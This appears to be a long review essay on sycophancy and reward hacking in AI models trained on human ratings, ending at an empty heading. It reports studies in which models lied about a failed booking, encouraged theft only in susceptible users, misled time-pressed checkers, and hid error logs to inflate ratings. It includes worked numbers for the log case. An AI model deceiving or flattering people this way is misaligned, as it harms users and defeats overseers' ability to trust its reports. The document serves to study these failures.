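Thumbs ratings can be a good measure of a model's usefulness if the model wasn't trained on them. Suppose a rating is the sum of a reply's usefulness and its flattery, which vary independently across the model's replies with standard deviations of 3 points and 1 point. The ratings then correlate with usefulness at 3/√10, or 0.95, so a company could use them to find the model's least useful replies.

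Suppose a company trains a model to raise its user ratings. Adding a compliment to almost any reply is easier than making the reply more useful. If training raises the average rating by 5 points through flattery and lowers it by 1 point through lost usefulness, because the model stops criticising people, the rating goes up by 4 points while the replies get worse. Training on the ratings made them a worse guide, because they had been a good one only while flattery hardly varied.

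Other reward signals can hold this back. OpenAI believes that its changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simple version with two signals is

r = (1 − w) × r_main + w × r_thumbs

where w is the weight on users' ratings. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply 2 points above the frank one. With w at 0.2, the frank reply leads by 0.4 points. With w at 0.4, it trails by 0.2. If the training penalty has a weight of 0.1 and the starting model gives the two replies equally often, as in the earlier example of the confident and cautious answers, the trained model gives the frank reply 98% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. OpenAI's account doesn't give its actual weights, but the example shows how a moderate increase in the weight on approval could reverse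 a model's behaviour.

### Teaching a model to find susceptible users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) showed in simulation how much worse this could get. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had already trained it to behave safely, and had other language models play its users. They trained the model on individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, so users didn't need to compare two replies. After each round, they trained it again on ratings from new conversations.

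In one task, users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another task, users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave it good ratings if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

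The ratings were wrong for different reasons in these two tasks. In the ticket task, the user could not see that the tool had failed, so anyone in that position could have been fooled. An outside rater with the tool's log would have caught the lie easily. In the therapy task, users saw everything the chatbot wrote and still rewarded the reply that was worse for them.

Most real people would presumably not reward a therapist for encouraging theft, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy task with a mixed population in which most users rewarded good advice and a small minority rewarded such encouragement. Background notes implied that the minority were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them and to behave appropriately with everyone else.

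Even a small group of susceptible users can matter. Suppose most users approve of a cautious reply 90% of the time and an encouraging one 10% of the time, while susceptible users approve of the cautious reply 20% of the time and the encouraging one 95% of the time.

| What the model does | Approval from the other 98% | Approval from the susceptible 2% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is cautious with everyone | 90% | 20% | 88.6% |
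| Encourages everyone | 10% | 95% | 11.7% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 90% | 95% | 90.1% |

Encouraging every user would sharply lower approval, but encouraging only susceptible users raises overall approval by 1.5 percentage points. An A/B test would show a slight improvement, and a reviewer who read 50 random conversations would find only one with a susceptible user on average.

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using an AI judge to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked better, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

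This experiment shows that training can produce targeting when susceptible users exist and the model can recognise them, but not how often that would happen in a real product. Williams and colleagues decided which users would reward harmful replies and put clear hints about them in the background notes. They argue that the setup is plausible for at least a small minority of real users, but real feedback is sparser and less consistent than in the experiment. In the closest real case covered here, the GPT-4o update, OpenAI described a general shift towards agreement rather than targeting of particular people.

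### How much does agreement earn?

Experiments with real people show that an assistant can gain their approval by taking their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with an AI for eight turns. One version of the AI endorsed what the person had done, and the other disapproved.

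On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the endorsing version were 1.04 points more convinced that they had been right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies more highly, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

The 800 conflicts were real, but nobody knows who was at fault in them, so some people may have been correct to believe they were in the right. Two further experiments, with 1,605 people, used dilemmas in which members of an online forum had already judged the person to be in the wrong. Endorsement had larger effects in those experiments, but the participants only imagined themselves in the situation and had nothing real at stake.

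All three compared endorsement with disapproval, so the disapproving AI could have caused part of the gap by making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues had considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as agreement.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. A second language model removed validating phrases from the neutral AI's replies. The researchers asked those with an AI to have 12 conversations over three weeks about personal dilemmas, such as whether to end a friendship. They chose situations in which uncritical support could do harm, so the results may overstate the effect of everyday use.

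After each conversation, people with the sycophantic AI felt more understood and found the conversation more helpful than people with the neutral one. But they reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). They didn't spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different. The wider benefits the researchers looked for, such as feeling better understood by other people, did not appear. The difference in satisfaction is small and the measure was exploratory, so the finding needs repeating. Still, a company that looked only at ratings after each conversation would have chosen the sycophantic version.

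Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a single-conversation experiment with 1,099 people about conflicts. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This makes it more likely that the disapproving replies caused part of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, although the two teams asked different questions.

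In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with 33% in an even split. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other styles to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Many users apparently knew that they were choosing it more for how it made them feel than for better guidance.

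### Accuracy, respect and better emails

Approval can also fail to reward accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, told one version to be mildly sycophantic and another to be strongly sycophantic, and gave the baseline no special instructions.

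The researchers first asked each version factual questions and then repeatedly pushed it towards a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. All four scored between 53% and 54.4% on a separate knowledge test without pressure, so the gap came mostly from how easily they gave in.

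Then 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. They rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They also found the objective version less satisfying than any of the others and trusted it less than the baseline.

Ratings for the baseline and the two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly. A company relying on these ratings could not have told a model that was right 59.6% of the time under pressure from one that was right 8.7% of the time. The baseline was already fairly agreeable, agreeing with users' stated views 71.7% to 79.9% of the time on three tests where 50% would be neutral, and extra flattery did not measurably raise ratings.

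In a second study, the objective version's frankness did not clearly benefit users. Another 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with feedback from one of the versions. An AI grader that was not told which version had been used scored the drafts from 0 to 5. Scores rose by 0.34 points with the objective version and 0.24 with the strongly sycophantic one, but the final quality did not differ significantly. The emails were easy to write, so honest criticism may not have been able to improve them much.

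The evidence for a trade-off between accuracy and approval is indirect. The accuracy scores came from factual questions, but the ratings came from policy debates with no correct answer, so no participant had to choose between a pleasant wrong answer and an unwelcome right one.

The objective version may also have sounded colder, since Naveed and Fain didn't separate agreement from tone. One of Cheng and colleagues' experiments varied endorsement and a warm, human-like style independently. Endorsement raised ratings of quality, but the warm style had no significant effect on them. This suggests people respond more to whether the AI takes their side than to how warmly it speaks. But a style can lack warmth without being blunt, so tone could still explain some of Naveed and Fain's result.

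### What Claude users approved of

Anthropic has a much larger body of feedback from people with problems of their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for conversations that could leave users less able to run their own lives, a risk it calls *disempowerment potential*. There are three kinds. In reality distortion, the assistant might agree that a user's neighbours are spying on them. In value judgment distortion, it might call a user's partner "toxic" without asking what matters to the user. In action distortion, it might write a breakup message that the user sends unchanged.

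Anthropic reported rates of severe distortion potential in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025: about 1 in 1,300 for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgment distortion, and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Moderate cases were more common. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate, at about 8% for moderate and severe cases together.

To see what users thought of such conversations, the researchers analysed another 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up. The table compares that baseline with the ratings for moderate and severe cases, and for conversations with signs that the user had adopted the belief or judgment or acted on the advice.

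| Kind of distortion | Thumbs-up rate when the potential was there | Thumbs-up rate when there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above the baseline | Above the baseline |
| Value judgment | Above the baseline | Well below the baseline |
| Action | Above the baseline | Well below the baseline |

Users seem to like the advice until they follow it, and then to change their minds unless they have come to believe something false, but part of this pattern comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They couldn't observe what users did outside the conversation, so they looked for signs within it. The signs that a user had acted on the advice often included regret, as when one wrote that a message they had sent "wasn't me". Changes in belief were identified from statements like "you've opened my eyes". People who express regret will naturally give worse ratings than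 people who express gratitude. Someone who sent the assistant's message, was pleased with the result and never mentioned it would not appear in the right-hand column.

The distortion ratings are also third-party judgments. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the distortion in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe, and more than 95% of its grades were within one level of human labels. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". *Who's in Charge?* warns against treating its figures as precise.

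The AI judge also lacked the facts it needed in many cases. When a user says that their partner is manipulative, the judge has only the user's account, just as the assistant did. It can detect that the assistant was too confident, but it can't determine whether the partner is manipulative. An ordinary human reader would have the same problem, and might also miss that a reply had accepted the user's framing without saying so.

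These ratings don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People with personal problems may simply be more grateful for help. The researchers found the same pattern within each topic, so differences between topics probably don't explain it, but differences between the people who discuss the same topic could still matter.

Ratings like these would matter most if Anthropic trained on them directly, so the researchers also tested a *preference model* (or reward model) that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model pick the best from increasingly large sets of replies. Its choices were neither much more nor much less disempowering than the average reply. A reward model trained for these broader aims thus seems to avoid strongly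 favouring disempowering replies, as one trained on raw thumbs data might, but it doesn't discourage them either.

### What if people want comfort, or someone else to decide?

A user may have good reasons to want what these studies count as a problem. After a bad day, someone may want sympathy more than a balanced assessment of how they behaved. Someone else may be tired of making decisions and happy to follow instructions. An outside rater who marks down every reply that meets these wants would replace the user's priorities with the rater's own, which also takes control away from the user.

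*Who's in Charge?* includes an example that seems to support this reply. A user has a report due at five o'clock, hasn't eaten by one, and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One answer tells the user to stop, eat whatever is within reach, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. The other gives much the same advice but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The researchers classed the first answer as disempowering, but the preference model scored it 0.84 and the second −0.14. Many hungry people with a deadline would also prefer the first answer, and it's hard to see what they would lose by getting it.

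The researchers accept part of this argument, saying that deferring isn't harmful in itself and that their results could reflect a lasting human wish to defer. Anthropic adds that users mostly weren't pushed into these exchanges, since they asked questions such as "what should I do?" and usually accepted the answers. Reducing flattery alone would therefore not remove the pattern.

Regret is one way to test the argument. If people had knowingly chosen to delegate, they should mostly stand by the result, but some clearly didn't. In about 50 cases, users sent messages that the assistant had written or coached to romantic interests, former partners or relatives, and many wrote back that they immediately regretted it. A common complaint was that they should have trusted their own intuition. They had received the script they asked for, so their request was a poor guide to what they would endorse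 later.

But the data can't show that such regret is typical. Moderate or severe action distortion potential appeared in about 0.9% of ordinary conversations, and signs that the user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018%, or about one in 50 of the conversations at risk. The true share could be much higher, because few people return to a chat to report that its advice went badly. Or most of the other 49 users may have got the help they wanted. Even expressed regret is ambiguous, since some messages would be rejected however well they were written. Asking users again once they know the outcome, known as hindsight feedback, would at least reach those who never come back to comment.

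Comfort is harder to judge, because being comforted is part of what the user wanted and no later event can show that it didn't happen. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic and neutral AIs about equally for practical advice and new perspectives, but rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support. However, when the researchers analyzed the advice themselves, they found that the sycophantic AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others. A user might not notice that difference, and it could hurt a friend or partner who never gets to rate the conversation.

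Regret is least useful as a signal when users have adopted a false belief. In another group of about 50 cases, users came to believe, for example, that the police were watching them, and some ended relationships or lost money as a result. Most said they still held the belief instead of expressing regret, and conversations of this kind kept their high ratings. Someone who still believes the police are watching has no reason to regret preparing for it. Their approval and lack of regret both depend on the belief, so neither is evidence that it is true, and someone has to check the facts another way.

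## Are detached raters harder to fool?

Suppose a chatbot tells Maya that her colleagues are plotting against her. A stranger who reads the transcript has no quarrel with the colleagues, gets no pleasure from hearing that Maya is right, has time to look things up, and doesn't have to think about what to type next. Any of these differences could make an outside rater harder to fool about a belief the assistant has encouraged, but none of them is evidence about whether the colleagues are plotting.

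### Watching someone else hear a lie

Psychologists have compared how well people detect lies when they take part in a conversation and when they only watch it. In *Interpersonal deception*, 50 observers each watched videos of an interviewer talking to two people, who either lied or told the truth. The interviewers believed what they heard more often than the observers did, and they were worse at detecting lies. *The Effects of Participation on the Ability to Judge Deceit* (2003) also reports that people who took part in a conversation judged their partner more leniently and less accurately than observers did.

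But observers aren't good at spotting lies either. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. These people could mostly see or hear the speaker, which someone reading a transcript can't, so the figures may not apply to chatbots. The results still suggest that a little extra suspicion helps much less than knowing the facts.

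### Do outsiders reward agreement less?

An outsider has less reason than the recipient to enjoy a compliment, but isn't necessarily neutral. Chan and Sengupta, in *Observing flattery*, argue that people who watch someone else receive a compliment compare themselves with that person spontaneously, even if they think well of whoever gave it. A rater might therefore dislike a warm reply for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

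In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 choices that Anthropic's paid workers had made between two replies, to see whether the workers favored replies that agreed with the user. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and how well a reply matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the choice. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, though truthfulness also helped. The workers had chatted with the model themselves, but mostly without needing its help.

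*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from Meta, suggests that the preference for agreement depends heavily on who is choosing. It compares the Anthropic data with Community Alignment and with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people enter their own prompts and vote for the better of two replies. An AI grader scored how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one.

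| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | Anthropic's workers | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless because the user is right. The groups differ when the user makes a wrong moral claim, such as insisting that a friend deserved a cruel message. People voting on their own prompts strongly favoured agreement in these cases, while Anthropic's workers barely did. As the stakes of the claim went from low to high, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points among Anthropic's workers.

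This fits the idea that people want agreement most when the problem is their own. But the three groups saw different prompts, different models' replies and different instructions, any of which could explain the gap. A fair test would show the same two replies to the person who wrote the prompt and to a stranger.

Researchers may also need to check that the user and the outside rater mean the same thing by sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy, based on people's ratings of other people's chats with AI. Its developers acknowledge that the scale might not work the same way for people rating their own conversations.

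### Attentive outsiders who still get it wrong

Sharma and colleagues also tested raters with no belief of their own to defend. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Crowdworkers, who were not allowed to use the internet, chose between a reply that explained the mistake and a persuasive reply that agreed with it. The researchers expected these workers to be more reliable than the user who held the belief. The workers usually chose the truthful reply, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. When they chose wrongly, they apparently didn't know enough to reject the persuasive reply. Flattery can't easily explain these errors, since that reply flattered somebody else.

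The reward model Anthropic used for Claude 2, which was trained partly on human judgments, had the same weakness. It scored the agreeable reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeable reply higher 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues had picked each agreeable reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, so these figures are for unusually persuasive sycophancy.

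Confident wording can also hide mistakes from outside raters. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure while writing summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but missed more in assertive replies. They also thought the cautious replies contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

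Inattention doesn't explain this well, because when Hosking and colleagues slipped in a reply to a different prompt, the crowdworkers rated it below the proper reply more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these replies as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Their general impression of a reply seems to have influenced how they judged its details. Across all replies, assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, though good replies may simply sound more assertive.

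In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired 35 experienced readers to check answers about long stories and 10 students to check computer programs, and paid them more when they were right. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten minutes per program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong output from small language models before and after RLHF.

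| Task and training signal | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' mistakes became more convincing, while their accuracy hardly improved. The students even spent slightly longer on each of the later programs, 558 seconds instead of 540, and wrote more tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test a student wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, yet the student caught its mistake because it often failed the first test a student tried.

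### What a 2026 correction changes

These results became a well-known warning about RLHF, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the code behind them. In the story task, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument from the model being trained, but not the story. The model being trained received only the story's opening, which in 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't identify correct answers, so the main way left to earn a higher score was to sound plausible.

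Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% when Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the full story produced most of the gain. Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as realistic, since human raters often can't check everything.

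The correction weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but it doesn't show that the raters were any better at judging answers. Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human part of the study. The readers in the original experiment accepted more wrong answers after training, even though they had the story, a bonus for accuracy and no personal interest in the answer. They mainly lacked time. The benchmark's correct answers came from groups of three to five people who read without a time limit, so people could answer these questions well given enough time.

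### When hiding a failure earns a better rating

The reward model that never saw the story is an extreme case of a common problem. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what RLHF teaches an AI when raters see only part of what it did. In their model, the rater looks at the visible evidence, guesses what probably happened, and rates that guess:

apparent value = sum of (probability the rater gives each possibility × its true value)

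Standard RLHF treats this apparent value as if the rater had seen everything. Lang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an assistant that installs software and can keep error messages out of the log. A hidden failure is slightly worse than a visible one because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. The numbers below are invented. When the log is empty, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried to install the software.

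| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | Success message | 10 | 10 |
| Installation failed, error shown | Error message | −5 | −5 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | Nothing | −6 | −0.6 |
| Assistant never tried | Nothing | 0 | −0.6 |

The empty log gets 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0, or −0.6. Hiding the error therefore makes the failure look 4.4 points better, even though it makes the outcome 1 point worse. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater comparing the two failed installations would choose the one with the hidden error about 99% of the time.

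Suppose installation works half the time. An assistant that always tries and reports its errors has an average true value and an average apparent value of 2.5. One that tries and hides its errors has a true value of 2.0 but an apparent value of 4.7, so training favours it. This stops only when the rater is more than 83% sure that an empty log means a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: the AI earns better ratings by making raters overestimate it more. More suspicion can cause the opposite problem, which they call *overjustification*. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 if the assistant leaves no message, and 9 if it prints a long report that the user doesn't want. If the rater thinks silence means success only 60% of the time and no attempt, worth 0, otherwise, the rater scores a silent success at 6. The assistant then learns to print the report,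 giving up real value to avoid being underestimated.

Lang and colleagues proved that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only two ways to go wrong in their model when the same events always produce the same visible evidence. If the top-rated behaviour isn't truly the best, and the truly best behaviour isn't top-rated, the top-rated behaviour must involve one or both of these failures compared with the truly best behaviour.

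This argument applies whether or not the rater is the user, because a stranger who reads the same log would make the same mistake as the person who wanted the software. A rater's judgment depends on the log and on how the rater thinks the assistant behaves. If raters knew that the assistant always tried to install the software and always hid its errors, they would read an empty log as a failure, and hiding errors would no longer improve its ratings. A paid rater who sees hundreds of logs, and learns how some of the installations turned out, could discover this habit more easily than a user who sees one log.

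Engineers can also account for what the rater can't see when they train the AI. Lang and colleagues' method for doing this found the best behaviour in three of four small simulations, while standard RLHF found it in none. But the researchers had to know exactly what the simulated rater would believe after seeing each log, which would be hard to work out for a real person.

### What the user sees and the observer doesn't

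A user who tries to open a program learns whether it opens. Users also know what a colleague actually said, which medicines they take, and whether the advice worked. A rater reading the transcript learns these facts only if the user mentions them.

A company can give an observer other evidence, such as the record of the failed booking in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT can read web pages the user never sees and still get the user's thumbs-up. An observer given those pages could check the answer against them.

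Observers can also compare conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that five assistants commented more favourably on arguments, poems and mathematics solutions when the user claimed to like them. Someone who submits one poem sees only one set of comments and can't know that the assistant would have been harsher if they had said they disliked it. An outsider who reads both sets of comments can see the bias without knowing anything about poetry.

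In a similar test, the assistants answered a question and the user replied that the answer didn't seem right. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The admission looks to the user like proof that they caught an error. An observer with the correct answer can see that there was no error, but one with only the transcript may be as convinced as the user.

### Does training help raters notice endorsement?

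Raters of emotional conversations often have no log or answer key to check, so they have to notice what a reply is doing. For *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer 2,991 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Two other AI models scored 8,930 of the replies for *soothing* (comforting the person), *reframing* (offering another way to see the situation) and *endorsing* (agreeing with the person's view of what happened or who was to blame). "They clearly don't respect you" is an endorsement, because it states someone else's attitude as a fact.

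The friend and therapist versions were both more soothing than the ordinary one, but the friend version endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist version endorsed less and reframed more. These differences were fairly small, with the friend version endorsing about 0.2 standard deviations more than the ordinary version and the therapist version about 0.1 less.

Chi and colleagues then asked 94 American adults to judge replies to 30 of the posts. Two trained annotators from a university counselling programme independently coded 60 of the same replies. Both annotators saw an endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters caught 18 of these (60%). With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. The lay raters caught 67% of the reframing, so endorsement may not be unusually hard to notice.

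Lay raters also found the three versions about equally helpful, scoring the ordinary one 2.73 out of 4, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78. They may still have cared about endorsement. Across the full set of replies, the friend version endorsed people's interpretations of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist version, so even if raters took a whole point off every such reply, the friend's average would fall by only 0.13 points relative to the therapist's. Chi and colleagues had decided in advance to treat scores less than half a point apart as equivalent.

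The trained annotators are also an uncertain standard. Their agreement with each other (kappa) was 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for reframing, but only 0.40 for endorsing. The lay raters' average scores for endorsing agreed with the annotators' average at 0.41, so as a group they were not clearly further from the annotators than the annotators were from each other. Individual lay raters barely agreed, though, much like the transcript readers in Svikhnushina and Pu's study. Raters who recognise an endorsement may also not know whether it was wrong, since someone who has been treated unfairly may deserve agreement.

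Despite the paper's title, nobody in this experiment rated a reply to their own post. The lay raters and trained annotators were all outsiders, so the experiment compares lay judgment with expert judgment and can't show whether users are easier to fool than observers. To test that, researchers would also have to show the replies to the people who wrote the posts.

### What detachment buys

On present evidence, detached raters are somewhat less willing to believe a conversation partner, and perhaps less eager to be agreed with on moral questions. This helps when someone asks whether they were right to cut off a friend, since users often approve of replies that distort their judgment. Detachment helps much less with a confident factual error, which a rater needs knowledge or time to check, and hardly at all with a hidden failure, which a rater needs the log to detect.

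Experts don't have to be detached, since the OpenAI staff who sensed something was off about GPT-4o had chatted with the model themselves. A company that replaces user ratings with ratings from strangers who have three minutes and a transcript removes one source of error but loses what the users knew about their own lives. It would probably gain more by giving its raters, whoever they are, the tool logs, the sources and enough time to read them.

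## Do people know whether an AI helped them, and does asking later improve the answer?

Even a user with every log and source in front of them may not be able to tell whether an AI helped. Help is a difference between two results:

help = result with the AI − result without it

Users can't see what result they would have got without the AI. A programmer who finishes a job in two hours with an AI can only guess how long it would have taken alone. Researchers can estimate the result without the AI by randomly choosing who gets the AI, or which tasks people may use it for, and then compare the measured help with the help people thought they got.

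### Fluent models and unfinished crosswords

In the crossword experiment by Lee and colleagues, 350 online workers spent about half an hour on a puzzle and could consult one of four early language models. Afterwards they rated the model out of 5. The table shows averages over all five puzzles.

| Model | Helpfulness | Fluency | Letters correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 3.14 | 3.65 | 63% |
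| TextBabbage | 2.27 | 3.14 | 47% |
| Jumbo | 2.20 | 2.30 | 56% |
| Davinci | 1.92 | 2.26 | 55% |

The ratings had some value, since the model that people found most helpful also had the most accurate users overall. But people rated TextBabbage about as helpful as Jumbo, even though TextBabbage's users got the fewest letters right. TextBabbage wrote fluently but was often wrong. When a player asked who won the 2018 World Cup, it answered "The United States". On one of the puzzles, even TextDavinci's users were significantly less accurate than others but more likely to call their model helpful. Lee and colleagues suspect that people mistook confident, fluent misinformation for help.

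This experiment didn't test anyone solving crosswords without a model, so the results can show that one model helped more than another, but not that any of them helped at all.

The same researchers found a different disagreement over summaries of news articles. Workers who corrected the models' drafts found TextDavinci the most helpful, rating it 4.20 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for TextBabbage. Outside judges who read the drafts rated TextBabbage's slightly more relevant and much more faithful to the article, judging 89% of them consistent with it, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's. TextBabbage tended to copy long passages, which makes a summary faithful but not necessarily a good starting point for an editor.

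Here the users knew how much editing the drafts took, which the judges didn't know. They changed about 12 words in a typical TextDavinci draft and 16 in a TextBabbage one, and the order of all four models was the same whether ranked by users' impressions of how much they had edited or by the actual counts. People can apparently report their own effort well when they don't have to imagine an alternative. However, an editor who overlooks a factual error also makes fewer changes, so a draft that got little editing may have needed more. The judges rated only the drafts, so their scores can't show which model led to better finished summaries.

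### Programmers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between how much people thought AI helped them and how much it actually did. In it, 16 experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for that task. The programmers recorded how long each task took and estimated the AI's overall effect at the end.

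The table converts the results into the time needed for a job that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The measured figure could plausibly be anywhere from 102 to 139 minutes, but none of that range overlaps with what anyone expected. After months of work with the tools, the programmers changed their estimate by only four minutes. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it, so they knew fairly well which tasks would be long, but they were wrong about the difference AI made.

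Screen recordings suggest how this could happen. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing nothing visible. Some said working with AI took less effort. They may have mistaken less effort for less time, although Becker and colleagues found the evidence unclear on whether people were accepting slower work because it was easier.

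The outside experts were further off than the programmers, but they were forecasting from a description of the study. Nobody asked them to watch the recordings and estimate the time saved, so their larger error doesn't show that detached observers are worse at judging help.

These results come from early-2025 tools and programmers who knew their projects unusually well, so they don't show how AI affects programmers now. METR (2026), the research organisation behind the trial, started a new one in August 2025 with 57 programmers and newer tools. Ten people returned from the original trial, and they took 18% less time when they could use AI. The newcomers took 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect.

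METR considers even these figures unreliable, largely because many programmers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without it, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed people and tasks for which AI probably saved the most time, and METR thinks the true speedup is larger. Its published results from the new trial don't repeat the comparison between felt and measured time.

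METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about the effect of AI on their work. The median worker reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes some less important jobs quick enough to be worth doing. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, even though they don't need it very much.

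METR had no measured results to compare these answers with, so it checked whether each person's answers were consistent with one another. They mostly were, but as with Ann's judgments of chatbot answers, consistency doesn't make them correct. The median worker also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the period when Becker and colleagues measured a slowdown. Both results could be right, because METR surveyed different people and asked about value rather than speed.

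Seven people gave answers of ten times or more to at least two of the questions about value. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It recommends that companies survey managers or productivity researchers, who might give less biased answers than the workers. A manager can compare many workers but, like the workers, can't see what any of them would have produced without AI. METR hasn't tested whether managers estimate the gain more accurately.

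### Students who didn't notice what they hadn't learned

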